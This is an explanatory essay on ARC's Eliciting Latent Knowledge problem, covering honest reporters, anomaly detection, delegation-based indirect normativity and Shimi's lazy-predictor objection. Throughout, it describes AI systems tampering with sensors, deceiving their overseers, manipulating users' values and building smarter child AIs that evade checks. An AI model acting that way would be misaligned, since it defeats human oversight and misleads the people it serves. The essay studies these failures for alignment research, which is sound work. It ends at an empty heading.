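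Christiano proposed training both answerers on top of the same world model and requiring them to agree on questions that people answer correctly. This requirement rules out most possible models of human behaviour, because in them people would use words incorrectly. If only one model in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would pass, describing how people behave takes 10,000 fewer bits. Describing the two answerers together takes 11,000 bits, so the net total is 1,000 bits, the same as for the predictor of human answers alone.

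This only removes honesty's disadvantage. To give it an advantage, Christiano added questions that an unaided person would get wrong but a more careful labelling process would get right. He called the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic". In July, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, based on joint work with him, identified many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them. By December, ARC was calling ELK central to alignment.

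These failed attempts are evidence that the translation is hard, but not that the other steps are easier, because Christiano did not put the same effort into those steps that year, at least in these posts. ARC's report has a similar limitation. It assumes that the assistants are honest and that imitative generalization works, and shows that the translation problem remains. This is a good argument that progress on the other steps would not make ELK unnecessary. To show that ELK is the hardest step, ARC would also need to assume a solution to ELK and see how hard the rest of the plan is.

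Solving ELK would make some of this work easier. People could accept opaque instructions, so the search would no longer be limited to knowledge they can read, and the raters could rely on the facts they were given. But developers would still need to make the search efficient enough to be practical, ensure that what it finds isn't another agent with its own goals, and ensure that the final AI keeps behaving well after training.

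Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, but the report gives no such figures for the other steps. If each of the other three independently had an 80% chance of working, ELK would be the riskiest step, but even with ELK solved, the plan would still have about a 49% chance of failing. ARC could therefore be right that ELK contains "much of the difficulty" of the plan even if solving it left the plan with only about an even chance of success.

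A better reason to single out the translation is that its errors can be harder to detect than errors in the other steps. If the search finds bad instructions, the cakes will taste bad. If the reward model is a poor copy of the raters, developers can ask the raters to score more futures and compare. But if the translation is wrong about futures that people cannot judge for themselves, developers have no independent answer to check it against. The same problem arises with an AI that behaves well only during training, since it would pass every test its developers ran before releasing it.

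## Why answers to plain factual questions might be enough

In the cake plan, people score whole futures, and ARC thinks they could do so by asking only about mundane facts. This task is much broader than the one in the vault example, where the question is whether one diamond is on its pedestal at one time. A very powerful system needs a goal that covers everything its actions might change, including things that happen long after everyone now alive has died.

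ARC doesn't expect a solution to ELK to answer the obvious question, "How good would the consequences of this action be?" People disagree about what "good" means, and judging a distant future might take new ideas. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an alien form of life. Deciding whether it has moral value could require concepts that humans lack, and a reporter that answers only in terms people already understand could not supply them. ARC would instead have people judge only what they can now, and leave the rest to people who will understand more.

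### Which questions count

Narrow elicitation is limited to questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening in the world. It leaves out definitional disputes, explanations of new concepts, and events, even important ones, that people have no way to ask about.

ARC would start with narrow questions in any case, because they are easier and current methods already fail on them. It also thinks there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely, since people who stay safe can put off the hard questions about what they want. If the world is going well, nobody should need to settle borderline cases of "alive" or "healthy". If it is hard to say whether the people in a forecast are alive, something has already gone wrong, and the raters can give that future a low rating without deciding whether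 they are.

If answers to plain factual questions are enough, researchers looking for a solution to ELK have no reason to discard a training method just because it cannot tell people what a good future would be.

### Why do the people in the footage look safe?

Suppose a forecast shows a family eating breakfast a year from now. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living, and a working camera recorded them. But the recording might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a screen. The figures at the table might be automata, or actors trained to look happy. They might even be the original family, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

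In all of these alternatives, someone or something has done extra work to make things look normal. A screen in front of a camera could show almost anything, and it shows a family at breakfast only because someone made it look right. A person whose neurons are under outside control could behave in many strange ways, and she behaves like herself only because something is impersonating her.

ARC therefore asks a reporter to distinguish the ordinary causal history from every other history that would produce the same footage. The reporter doesn't have to say which of the others took place. If someone has kidnapped the father and put a double in his chair, the reporter doesn't need to explain how. ARC would even accept the answer "it just happened by chance", as long as the reporter does not claim that the man in the chair is the father having a normal morning.

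A replaced chair illustrates how this works when the AI and the person think differently. The AI might describe the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, with no lasting objects. If a person asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago, the AI should still answer "yes", because her picture of the world explains that the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. If someone had instead removed the chair at 7:05 and put a carefully chosen identical one in its place, the chair would look the same at 7:06 because of that choice. It would then be unambiguously wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if the swap relied on physics she doesn't understand, or replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time within that minute.

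Some questions remain unclear even when everyone has the facts. Suppose people ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. ARC would not require an answer to whether the result counts as a strawberry, since nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms qualify. But people can ask where the object came from. If it came from a plant, they can ask where the plant came from, and so on back through seeds and earlier plants to one that was growing before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the object from atoms, this chain of ordinary explanations breaks at the first step, and the reporter's best answer might be that something happened that the questioner can't understand. A person who wants real strawberries can insist on the ordinary history without defining "strawberry".

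ARC hopes to treat people the same way. Checking that a person changed from one day to the next by eating, sleeping and talking to friends doesn't require a definition of a healthy mind.

### When an honest defence looks abnormal

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to turn this test into a procedure. Developers collect cases in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe. They then find an explanation, in terms of the model's computation, for why the model predicts a steady image of the diamond in those cases. When the model predicts a steady image in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies.

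For example, a robber might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image is normally steady because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but after the swap it is steady because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation would fail even if every atom in the copy were in the correct position. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

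Defining an "explanation" precisely enough for this is a research problem in itself, and ARC acknowledges that it had no adequate definition. Even an adequate definition would leave a difficulty, because if nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training cases, stopping a thief is an unusual reason for the diamond to look safe, just as tampering is.

The proposed rule for sorting good reasons from bad makes the problem clearer. Say the diamond can look safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N in the training cases. Developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than a small fraction ε of the cases where it looks safe. Any set S of reasons might then be the full set of good ones if

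Σ p_k (for k in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

To be cautious, developers accept a new case only if every such set accounts for it. With ε at 0.5% and some invented training data, the rule gives these results:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share when thefts are rare | Share when thefts are common |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| The AI stops a thief | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.2% | 0.2% |
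| Verdict on a new successful defence | Flagged | Accepted |
| Verdict on new tampering | Flagged | Flagged |

When thefts are rare, "nobody tries to steal it" alone covers more than 99.5% of the cases, so it could be the only good reason. The rule would then flag successful defences as well as tampering. If thefts are common, any set of reasons that covers 99.5% of the cases must include successful defences, so the rule accepts them.

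Developers could therefore stage more thefts during training. But they cannot stage every defence a very capable AI might invent, and an owner who had to reject every unfamiliar defence would lose much of the benefit of a capable guard. ARC replies that such a system could still do some superhuman things, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason.

It also suggests adding a second sensor as a remedy, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there, which also explains why the readings agree. After tampering, the two readings have separate explanations, neither of which involves a diamond. Developers would look for an explanation that covers each reading separately, then check whether it also has to account for their agreement. The defence would pass this test and the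 tampering would fail it, at least in simple cases. Whether this works more generally depends on what explanations are like, and ARC set it aside until it knew more.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* also explores whether developers could need less, relying only on the fact that tampering is "weird", meaning conceptually distinct from whatever normally produces the predictions. There is a little experimental evidence that a model's internals can reveal such differences. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, researchers trained detectors on the internal features of models that behave abnormally in certain cases. The detectors identified the abnormal cases very well, but only on some tasks. The researchers had also planted the abnormal behaviour themselves, and a capable planner's tampering might be much harder to distinguish from its ordinary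 work.

These difficulties concern one way of carrying out the test. ARC could abandon that method and still judge any other reporter by whether it distinguishes ordinary histories from faked ones.

### Handing the hard questions on

With reliable answers about ordinary histories, people could judge the near future. ARC gets from those judgments to a goal for the distant future through a form of indirect normativity that relies on repeated delegation.

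H₀ is the person making the decision today. Her AI is considering many actions, each leading to a different possible world, and those worlds contain people she could hand the decision to, usually versions of herself. One candidate might be "me tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight", and another "me tomorrow if it doesn't".

1. H₀ asks factual questions about what happens to each candidate over the next 24 hours, and picks the one she would most like to delegate to. If she would miss a meal with the door unlocked but not with it locked, she will probably prefer the version of herself behind the locked door. She can also pick somebody else, for example if she is about to die or thinks that another person would decide more wisely. Her choice is H₁.

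2. H₁ then picks H₂ from the same range of possible worlds, using the same kind of questions. Since H₁ exists only in a forecast, nobody can actually ask her, so the AI predicts what she would say.

3. H₂ picks H₃, H₃ picks H₄, and so on for a long time. The final delegate is H_limit.

4. The AI takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like best.

In symbols, let U_t(h) be how much H_t would like to delegate to a candidate h, judging by what has happened to h in the short term, and let V(a) be how much H_limit would like the action a. Then

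H_{t+1} = argmax over h of U_t(h), and the chosen action is argmax over a of V(a).

H₀ only has to judge whether tomorrow's candidates have been fed, are unharmed and are still themselves. She never evaluates V, so it doesn't matter that she has no opinion about the moral status of alien life. If each of her successors learns a little and chooses well, somebody far along the chain will understand that question, and that person's answer will count towards what the AI does today.

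In this procedure, the predictor forecasts what a person would say on camera, which is the ordinary prediction it was built for. But a forecast of H₁ saying "I'm well, and here is my choice" is useless if H₁ is an actor or an automaton. People need ELK so that the reporter can tell them whether H₁ is really who she appears to be, which is a question about ordinary causal history. The plan can therefore use narrow factual answers to reach a verdict about values, as long as it gets the verdict itself by predicting people.

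ARC describes a simplified version. In practice, H₀ would have AI assistants to point out important considerations, and each delegate would judge what was happening in the world as well as choose a successor. Some delegates would be in a bad position, perhaps with no food for the night, and would wish the AI had done something different earlier. The AI should use that information, but this would make the procedure considerably more complicated.

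It also has to answer conditional questions, such as what H₀ would say next week if it took one action now and another later. ARC isn't sure it's reasonable to ask this of a model, but thinks it might be, because any agent that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

### What the AI and the people have to be like

The procedure depends on ARC's assumption that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while their AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence. ARC also assumes that people would accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for later generations to work out what is good, and meanwhile do the basics by present moral standards. Looking after people in this way must also be compatible with acquiring resources. Christiano has called roughly these assumptions "strategy-stealing", meaning that an aligned AI can gain influence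 for people by the same methods an unaligned AI would use for itself.

This assumption could fail if protecting people slowed an AI's growth. An unaligned rival doesn't have to keep people fed or the air breathable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AIs start with equal resources. The rival's grow by 10% a year, and the other's by only 9% because it also has people to protect. After a century, the rival would have about two and a half times as much. Giving up a large amount of resources once, at the start, would do less damage over time than growing slightly slower forever. The assumption therefore depends on protection using few resources in the long run, which ARC doesn't try to demonstrate.

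The AI must also predict its delegates well enough. ARC accepts that it couldn't know in any detail what somebody would think after centuries of reflection, but it might not need to. Whatever future people conclude, they will be unhappy if they have no power to act on it. An AI that knows only this much has good reason to keep them safe, gather resources that could serve many purposes, and wait. An unaligned AI that seeks power has a similar problem, since it has to gather resources for later copies of itself, which will do the same for still later copies. ARC hopes that an equally capable aligned AI can handle a long chain of delegates too, and only needs to add some understanding of what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

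This answer is plausible for resources that people can later use however they like, but less convincing for decisions that cannot wait. Suppose an AI has to decide this year whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. If it floods the valley, later people cannot get the original back, however much flexible influence they have. The AI would have to guess what they would prefer, or be very reluctant to do anything permanent.

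### How quickly small mistakes add up

H₀ might choose a slightly worse successor by mistake, and that successor might make another mistake. If each handover has an independent probability p of going wrong, and nobody repairs a bad one, the probability that a chain survives n handovers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With daily handovers, n is about 3,650 after ten years.

If each daily handover has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 2.6% of chains survive ten years. If the chance is 0.001%, about 96% do, but survival still falls to about 2.6% after a thousand years. For a chain to have an even chance of surviving ten years, the chance of a bad handover can be no more than about 1 in 5,300.

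ARC considers the risk reasonable and "essentially inevitable", because ordinary life has it too. People decide every day whom to spend time with, what to read and which habits to keep, which affects who they will be tomorrow. Anyone who hopes to be wiser in twenty years already relies on thousands of successive versions of herself, each shaping the next. ARC admits it isn't at all clear that the process leads somewhere good, but says people would face basically the same question without AI. Cautious people could keep growing slowly, as they do now, while an AI stops others from overtaking them.

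The comparison with ordinary life also suggests that the calculation is too pessimistic. People do recover from bad decisions. If 0.1% of good chains go wrong each day but 1% of bad ones recover, the proportion in good condition settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, however long the process runs. Whether delegation leads anywhere good therefore depends at least as much on whether people notice and correct their mistakes as on how often they make them. (Somebody who deliberately manipulated the delegates would try to make sure that they did not.)

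But the procedure also differs from ordinary life in a way that ARC's reply doesn't fully address. Normally, a person's experiences during one day shape who she is the next. H₀ instead picks her favourite successor from all the candidates her AI is considering. If there are millions of them, she is likely to pick one she overrates, for the same reason that a planner tends to pick plans that its evaluator overrates. ARC recognises this danger and notes that people might do better to delegate to a distribution of possible successors than to a single one who could be unusually likely to choose badly. This should help, but the error rate might still be higher than in everyday life, and nobody has measured either rate.

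### Taking human values directly from the model

A model that predicts people very well might already contain a good account of what they value. If so, going through thousands of imaginary delegates to find out what people value might be unnecessary.

Sam Marks considered this more ambitious alternative in a 2022 post. In older alignment proposals, which he groups as "value learning", one AI would learn human values, which would then be given to a second AI as its utility function, the quantity it tries to maximise. Marks points out that the second AI would have two copies of human values, one in its utility function and one in its model of the world, because predicting people requires understanding what they want.

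Knowledge of what people really want should be easier to get into an AI's world model than into its utility function, because developers can train a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what happens but have no similar way to check a proposed utility function. Marks's three-step plan is therefore to train a strong predictor and elicit its knowledge of what people really want, turn that knowledge into a utility function, and use the function to train an agent.

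He describes the plan in order to illustrate the appeal of ELK, and doesn't expect it to work. "Human values" are complex and have no clear boundaries, so extracting them from a model would be much harder than finding out whether somebody has tampered with a sensor. He also questions whether they would be there to extract. People might have no stable values at all, only short-term habits of thought that produce inconsistent answers when somebody asks them to compare two futures. Or their values might depend on details of the brain that a system could ignore while still predicting their behaviour very well. (Even with the right utility function, the agent that developers trained on it might pursue something else.)

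Under ARC's delegation scheme, the model doesn't need to contain a finished set of values. If H₀ has inconsistent views about the distant future, her successors can spend centuries resolving them, and the AI has to predict only roughly what they will want. Marks presents the scheme as a speculative way to carry out his second step using only narrow answers, and calls it "pretty crazy but not obviously impossible". He thinks somebody may come up with a less crazy one.

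He also describes narrow ELK as a stopgap that could keep people safe until they solve alignment some other way. The stopgap requires much less than ARC's full scheme, because people can veto dangerous plans without working out what H_limit would want.

### Some questions may have no settled answer

One objection in the comments on ARC's announcement of the problem is that, in some strange futures, a plain question has no definite answer. For example, doctors might replace a person's neurons with electronic parts over twenty years, and at the end something with her memories says that it feels fine. Two people could know every physical fact about the case and still disagree about whether she is alive, so an honest reporter has no unambiguous answer to give.

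ARC would have raters mark such a future down. This is reasonable for a single surprising change, but the delegation procedure allows gradual ones. On each day of those twenty years, she is almost the same person she was the day before, and each version of her might happily delegate to the next. H₀ might reject the final result if she saw it, but she may never find a day on which to object if she only looks one day ahead.

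A cautious H₀ could refuse the first electronic neuron. But the implants might be curing a disease, and rejecting every path towards unclear cases would rule out some futures that people want. ARC would probably leave this to the delegates, who would have more time to decide what counts as survival. That is consistent with the rest of the plan, though people would then settle the question partly by turning into the delegates who answer it.

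A question can also be unclear because the concept behind it is faulty. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that "miasma", or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the AI is asked whether there was miasma. ARC's intuition is that the AI should answer "yes" if the illness spread in the usual way, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, it should answer "no", because the same pattern then has a different cause. But ARC would not count a wrong answer here as a failure of ELK, because the concept of miasma is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

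This makes sense as a rule for research, since it stops people from rejecting a training method over a philosophical puzzle, but it gives less support to the claim that narrow answers are enough for safety. "Happy" or "conscious" might turn out to be a concept like miasma, and people care about both when they decide whether a future is good. The daily comparison reduces the problem because H₀ only has to say which of two tomorrows she prefers, which doesn't require an exact theory of happiness. The problem would still be serious if her choice depended on a distinction that her concepts got wrong.

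### Reasonable people who disagree

ARC assumes that the people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning at least as complex as that in its own report. This is a demanding standard, since the report is long and technical, and H₀ could be anyone who owns an AI. Assistants could help her with the reasoning but could not make her want to be reasonable. Someone determined never to change her mind might choose successors who share that determination for as long as the process runs. ARC can fairly say that such people exist without AI too, but an AI that carried out their wishes very effectively would give them much more influence.

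ARC also deals only briefly with how to combine different people's views. It describes an AI acting for one person, and says that the discussion applies almost word for word to a firm, a group of friends or a neighbourhood. But disagreement can arise even with one person, because her AI can't be certain what tomorrow will bring. She therefore hands over to a range of possible successors, who may want different things. ARC suggests choosing the next range to maximise expected utility as judged by a randomly chosen member of the present range. It accepts that this raises questions about aggregation, and believes that people can resolve them.

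For example, three equally likely successors might score two options, A and B. The first two each give A a 6 and B a 5, while the third gives A a 2 and B a 5. B wins by 15 points to 14, although two of the three prefer A. If both of the third successor's scores were halved, she would still prefer B by the same ratio, but A would win by 13 to 12.5. The outcome depends on how her scale compares with the others', and no fact about what will happen under A or B determines that. In a neighbourhood, people would also have a reason to exaggerate their scores.

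People already make decisions together without a common scale, by voting, bargaining or leaving one another alone, and ARC's scheme could perhaps borrow from these methods. Any of them would change which delegates get chosen, and so what the AI does. Honest answers would let the neighbours find out what each option would do to them, but they would still need to agree on how to choose between the options.

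## Harms that truthful answers would not reveal

Even a reporter that never gave a false answer could leave people exposed to some harms. A clever influence on someone's values may look to her exactly like ordinary luck, so none of her questions would reveal it. ARC discusses this danger in an appendix on what it calls subtle manipulation. The predictor may also fail to represent a harm, so the reporter cannot reveal it. Adam Shimi and three other researchers raised this problem a couple of months after ARC's report came out.

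### An advertisement with a delayed effect

In ARC's chain of delegates, each person picks a successor by looking only a day or so ahead. She can see that tomorrow's version of her has eaten and has not been shot, but not whether everything is going well. Someone may have talked her future self into a position she would never really endorse. ARC also imagines a virus that hardly affects her behaviour in the short term but eventually gives her completely different values.

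ARC's main example is a woman who watches a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible picked it for her. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over how she came to this view and find nothing wrong. ARC plans to judge outcomes by what people conclude after time to reflect, so the paperclips would count as a success, and her AI would have no incentive to warn her about the advertisement.

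Narrow elicitation doesn't help because it only separates the causal histories people understand from everything else. It can expose a swapped chair because the swap makes her explanation of what she sees false. But she has no such explanation for why she saw this advertisement rather than another. As far as she can tell, it was chance, so the marketer's choice doesn't contradict anything she believes.

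She wants to know whether the advertisement influences her in a way she would object to. Asking whether somebody chose it in order to influence her would not settle this, because the honest answer would be "yes" for nearly every advertisement. If the advertisement works for reasons she cannot understand, a reporter that answers only in her own terms cannot tell her whether she would object.

A narrow reporter would still reveal that everyone is dead in a future where a screen shows happy people. It would also correctly say that people are safe, even if nobody can follow the reasons why. But it would give the same answer if somebody were manipulating those people.

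One factual question would expose the marketer, "Will I be making paperclips in five years?", because the "yes" would alarm her. But people change their minds about important things over five years, often for good reasons. If she rejected every future in which she came to disagree with her present self, she would never learn anything, and she delegated so that she could learn.

The most direct solution would be a more ambitious version of ELK that told a person whether something they wouldn't approve of had influenced a decision. ARC thinks the approaches in its report probably couldn't do this. Without another way to deal with manipulation, researchers might do better to drop those approaches and work on ones that could scale up to the harder problem, so ARC has a strong interest in finding one.

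### Averaging over the people she might have become

ARC's remedy relies on the fact that manipulation is rare by default, because it happens only when somebody selects their actions very carefully. ARC therefore would not ask the AI about subtle manipulation at all, or even about whether a person's neurons are full of tiny machines that could control when the neurons fire but aren't doing much at the moment.

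Suppose she might have seen any one of 1,000 advertisements. She doesn't know how any of them would affect her values, so beforehand she has no strong preference about which one she sees. The 1,000 possible versions of her, each of whom sees a different advertisement, are equally acceptable to her as delegates. If only one version comes to love paperclips, and the AI gives each version an equal say, that version's view gets a weight of 0.001.

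With some invented scores out of 10, the effect on the AI's choice looks like this.

| Who is judging | Score for a future full of paperclips | Score for an ordinary good future |
|---|---|---|
| The one converted viewer | 10 | 0 |
| Each of the other 999 | 1 | 8 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 1.009 | 7.992 |

If the AI listened only to the viewer who saw the marketer's advertisement, it would help her make paperclips. It has no reason to if it goes by the average across her equally acceptable selves, because most of them would dislike what she ended up doing. This holds even if nobody works out how the advertisement changes people or discovers that any manipulation took place.

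This only works if the scores are capped. If the converted viewer could give the paperclip future 10,000 instead of 10, the average would rise to about 11 and the paperclips would win. A marketer who knew how the AI combined the scores would therefore try to turn a viewer into a fanatic. A cap of 10 prevents this, but it also stops anyone from expressing that one outcome is thousands of times better than another.

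The remedy also depends on conversion being rare. With the scores in the table, the paperclip future wins once more than about 41% of the possible viewers convert. A single marketer looking for one extraordinary advertisement would fall far below that share. But if most advertisements came from people pushing in the same direction, the average would shift that way too, and the viewer would be no better protected than she is now.

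Averaging could suppress good influences too. Suppose one of the thousand films is an unusually clear documentary about how farms treat animals, and she changes her diet after watching it. If the other 999 versions of her never come across the argument, her new view also gets a weight of 0.001. She can partly avoid this by deciding in advance that she would rather delegate to someone who has watched documentaries from people she trusts, since the averaging covers only futures she likes equally well. But she can't do that for an argument whose value she can't recognise until she hears it.

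ARC presents this as its "current best guess" about how people will deal with subtle manipulation, and says that formalising it involves many complications. It concludes only that the idea is plausible enough that researchers shouldn't reject an approach to ELK merely because it cannot recognise subtle manipulation. That is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but it doesn't establish that narrow answers are enough for safety, since that would require the remedy to work.

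### When most possible futures are wrong

ARC's own counterexample is about air. Humans are adapted to an atmosphere with a certain composition and pressure. Suppose slightly different air causes no immediate problem but very slowly makes people go crazy. If the process is slow enough, an outside observer might not notice anything wrong, because by the time consequences appear, they are subtle and far removed from anything in her experience.

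An AI considering 100 possible atmospheres might find that people stay sane in only one of them, the one we breathe now. If all 100 look equally good to a person beforehand, and the AI averages the views she would hold in each, the deranged versions of her get 99% of the weight. The AI would conclude that going crazy is the correct result of careful reflection and treat the sane version's views as a suspicious exception.

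This is the same calculation that protected her from the marketer. In both cases, one unusual condition produces an unusual conclusion. With the advertisement, this happens because somebody chose the condition for that effect, and with the atmosphere, it happens because human reasoning depends on the condition. The AI cannot tell from the averages which case it is looking at.

In response, ARC treats the average as a default that arguments can overturn. One such argument is that a particular situation is most like the environment people have lived in, and so is most likely to produce good judgment. This argument would favour ordinary air even if nobody understood why other air drives people mad. The AI would look for new conditions that could distort people's thinking, and act cautiously when uncertain. It might isolate people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to let things change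 slowly.

ARC explicitly rejects the seemingly simpler rule of favouring whatever would have happened if nobody had consulted the AI, because the marketer's advertisement might have run anyway. Similarity to the past is a better guide, but an AI that strongly preferred familiar conditions could have delayed antibiotics and universal schooling.

ARC doesn't regard the atmosphere as an alignment problem as such. Because there is no intelligent adversary, it expects that people could do well enough by moving slowly and using fairly simple reasoning at first. It also notes that rapid technological change could put people in strange environments whatever they do about AI. These points are fair, but the exception still requires the AI to judge which conditions are good for human thought, while the averaging rule was supposed to spare it from judging which influences on people are legitimate.

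### What would the marketer have done otherwise?

ARC's averaging rule also requires the AI to predict a great many counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if something had gone differently.

Suppose the AI considers 1,000 actions it could take, none of which affects which advertisement she sees. She then sees the marketer's advertisement and comes to love paperclips in all 1,000 futures, so the average strongly favors paperclips. To get the intended result, the AI must also vary what the marketer does, so ARC would extend the set of possible worlds to include actions that adversaries could take.

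There is some reason to think an AI could do this. The marketer had to predict the long-term effects of many possible advertisements to find the one that worked. If her AI is equally sophisticated, it should be able to make similar predictions and find that in most worlds she doesn't value paperclips. An AI that had no idea adversaries might exist couldn't defend her at all.

ARC thinks the most likely case may be in between, where the AI knows abstractly that a marketer is optimising for something but can't list the particular advertisements he considered. ARC hopes that the abstract reasoning the AI uses to estimate the effects of his optimisation would also let it estimate what would have happened without that optimisation. It describes this as plausible but far from certain.

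Even a very well-informed AI would need to know which counterfactual people meant. "What if the marketer had shown her something else?" could mean that he has the same goal but his favourite advertisement isn't available. He would then use the next most persuasive one, and she would probably still end up making paperclips. It could also mean that he picked an advertisement at random, in which case she almost certainly wouldn't. The remedy needs the second reading, but it is hard to say in general which features of an adversary to hold fixed and which to vary. This is even harder when the other agent is a future copy of the AI itself, which will also be weighing options.

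Counterfactuals about the AI's own actions are easier for ELK, because a planner that compares many actions already has to predict the result of each, and ELK could draw on those predictions. But the AI may not have needed to predict what an adversary would do in circumstances that won't arise, and an honest reporter can't report a prediction the AI never made.

ARC admits that this may be an additional step beyond ELK, and that it could well remain an open problem for indirect normativity even after someone solves narrow elicitation. ARC also knows of no other approach to alignment that needs counterfactuals for similar reasons, so it can't tell whether existing philosophical work on counterfactuals would help. The claim that ELK may be sufficient for outer alignment therefore depends on solving a problem that ARC's report leaves open, as well as on overcoming the practical difficulties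 of searching for knowledge and training on the resulting reward.

### An AI that finds it easier to persuade than to provide

A person's own AI could have an incentive similar to the outside marketer's. ARC wants the AI to carry out complex plans that give people flexible influence over the future, and to judge those plans by how happy future people are with the results. Making money in a competitive economy is difficult, and it could be much easier to persuade someone to be delighted with whatever she has.

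Suppose one plan earns a person a large sum, and she then rates the result 7 out of 10. Another plan earns her nothing but persuades her to be so easily satisfied that she rates the result 10. If the people living in each future judge it, the AI will choose the second plan.

ARC would separate the people who evaluate a future from the people who live in it. A person in one possible future would judge another by asking the present AI what it predicts will happen there, much as the vault's owner asks about a plan before approving it. An outside evaluator might give the second plan a score of only 2, since she can see that its inhabitant has no money and she hasn't been made to feel good about it. Because the inhabitants don't give the scores, making them easy to please can't improve a plan's score.

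This seems a good answer to that trick, and it needs only ordinary facts about how much money someone has. But the evaluator may not want the same things as the people whose future she is judging, and ARC lists this among several serious complications. The AI might also gain by influencing the evaluator. Keeping her out of the future she judges does not protect against that, so ARC would still need something like the averaging rule.

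### A predictor that stops following the diamond

Even the much simpler question of whether the diamond is still in the vault can get a misleading answer. Shimi's *Is ELK enough?* (2022) starts from a plan that permanently fakes normal readings from every sensor, which the post calls "going into the matrix". If the diamond has been stolen, an honest reporter can answer "no" only if the predictor still tracks the diamond.

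Once the predictor has inferred that the sensors will stay faked, it may not need to model the real diamond, which no longer affects anything it has to predict. It still has to predict a picture of a diamond, which behaves exactly as the real diamond would have if nobody had touched it. The predictor could therefore save computation by reusing its model of the real diamond to keep track of the picture. It would then represent only one diamond, and a reporter that faithfully translated that representation would answer "yes" when asked whether the diamond was in the vault, even if the vault was empty.

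ARC's more technical description of the predictor helps to explain why training might allow this. ARC uses a variational autoencoder, a type of network that predicts data by way of a compressed description, z. One part of the network takes the earlier footage and a proposed action and predicts z. Another part infers z after seeing the later footage as well, and a third part uses z to reproduce that footage. The reporter answers questions by reading z. Leaving out some technical detail, training tries to reduce

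loss = KL(predicted z, inferred z) − log p(later footage | z).

KL here measures how much the network's predicted description differs from its final one. The other term shrinks as the network reproduces the footage more accurately.

Suppose z consists of v, which contains everything that affects the faked footage, and d, which gives the real diamond's location. Then d doesn't affect how well the network reproduces the footage. Given v, the footage provides no further information about d, so d also adds nothing to the KL term. A predictor that tracks the diamond therefore has exactly the same loss as one that doesn't. The one that doesn't needs less computation for this, so it can use the remainder to predict something that affects its loss.

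Real predictors might not behave this way. In most training footage the sensors would be working, so the network would need a good general method for tracking objects around a room. A lazy predictor would also have to recognise when the faking was permanent and then switch to a shortcut. Continuing to track the objects might be easier. Shimi claims only that lazy predictors are possible, somewhat more efficient and just as accurate, not that they are likely. That is enough for a counterexample under ARC's worst-case standard, but someone who only wanted a method that worked on the networks people actually build might not be very worried.

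By ARC's informal test for knowledge, the lazy predictor doesn't know where the diamond is, because nothing in it tracks the diamond any more. ARC's guarantee covers only what the system knows, so the reporter could say the diamond is in the vault when the vault is empty and still count as a complete solution to ELK.

ARC could broaden its definition of knowledge to include facts that the predictor could work out but doesn't use, but that would make the problem harder in another way. If knowledge means only what the predictor uses to get a low loss, there is some hope that the reporter won't need to be more complex than the predictor. There is no such limit on what a reporter might have to do to work out everything the predictor could have inferred.

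### The plan that builds a smarter AI

The owner can still catch the lazy predictor by asking about tampering, since it could stop tracking the real diamond only because it knew the sensors would stay faked. But Shimi found it disturbing that an unambiguous question about a simple physical object wasn't enough.

The post then considers plans that build a "child AI" smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out exactly what the child will do. It can predict only that, whatever the child does, the sensors will show what they would have shown if nobody had done anything. Shimi compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you probably can't predict his next move but can predict that you will lose.

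A lazy predictor could stop modeling events once the plan has built the child. It wouldn't work out whether the child steals the diamond, and might not even work out whether the child interferes with the cameras, because neither affects its forecast. An honest reporter might then be unable to answer "yes" when the owner asks about tampering.

This undermines an argument for preferring a reporter to more cameras, which is that the predictor must represent whatever is fooling the cameras. That is plausible if the predictor needs the details of the trick to forecast what the cameras will show. It doesn't follow if the predictor forecasts the images because it predicts that something cleverer than itself will find some way to produce them.

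The owner could again expose the plan with a question, this time by asking whether it builds a child AI that could tamper with the sensors. The predictor needs to know this to take its shortcut. But she has now gone from asking about the diamond to asking about the sensors, and then about things that might affect the sensors. Shimi leaves the next step to the reader. Shimi says that there seems to be a suitable question each time, and doesn't claim that the sequence goes on forever or that ELK is impossible. The worry is that there may be many more such examples, and that people would need to know all of them before they could trust a "yes" about the diamond.

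A person overseeing an AI that answers truthfully is like someone who hires a programmer to build an app without really knowing what she wants. The programmer answers all her questions truthfully, but she may not know which ones to ask.

One way to cut the sequence short would be to ask whether anything in the plan could make the sensors show something other than what is in the room. This question covers both the faked sensors and the child AI. But it also covers any plan that leaves a competent thief at large, since he could tamper with a camera too, so rejecting every plan that gets a "yes" might leave her with none. Asking how likely a false reading is would be more useful, but a lazy predictor may not have worked out the probability either.

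### Can an AI exploit what it doesn't know?

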